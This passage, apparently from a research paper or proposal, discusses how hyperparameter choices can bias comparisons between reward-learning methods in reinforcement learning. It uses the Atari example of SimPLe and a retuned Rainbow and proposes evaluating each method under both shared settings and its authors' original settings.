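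Using each method's original settings can also bias a comparison, because those settings were usually tuned on the true reward and may suit only the original tasks and budget. Obando-Ceron and colleagues give an example from Atari. A new method, SimPLe, beat the older Rainbow when both had little practice. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the short budget, and it beat SimPLe.

The best approach is to test each method with the shared settings and again with the optimiser, starting policy and settings its authors chose, and to report both results. Both tests would use the same demonstrations and the same amount of practice. The second set would add 20 cells, or 2,000 runs, if limited to each reward's usual form, the smallest and largest budgets and both demonstrators. A reward that performs best in both tests is a good choice for most users. If it performs best only with its authors'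 settings, the complete method may be worth using, but the result can't be credited to the reward. If it performs best only with the shared settings, those settings may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.
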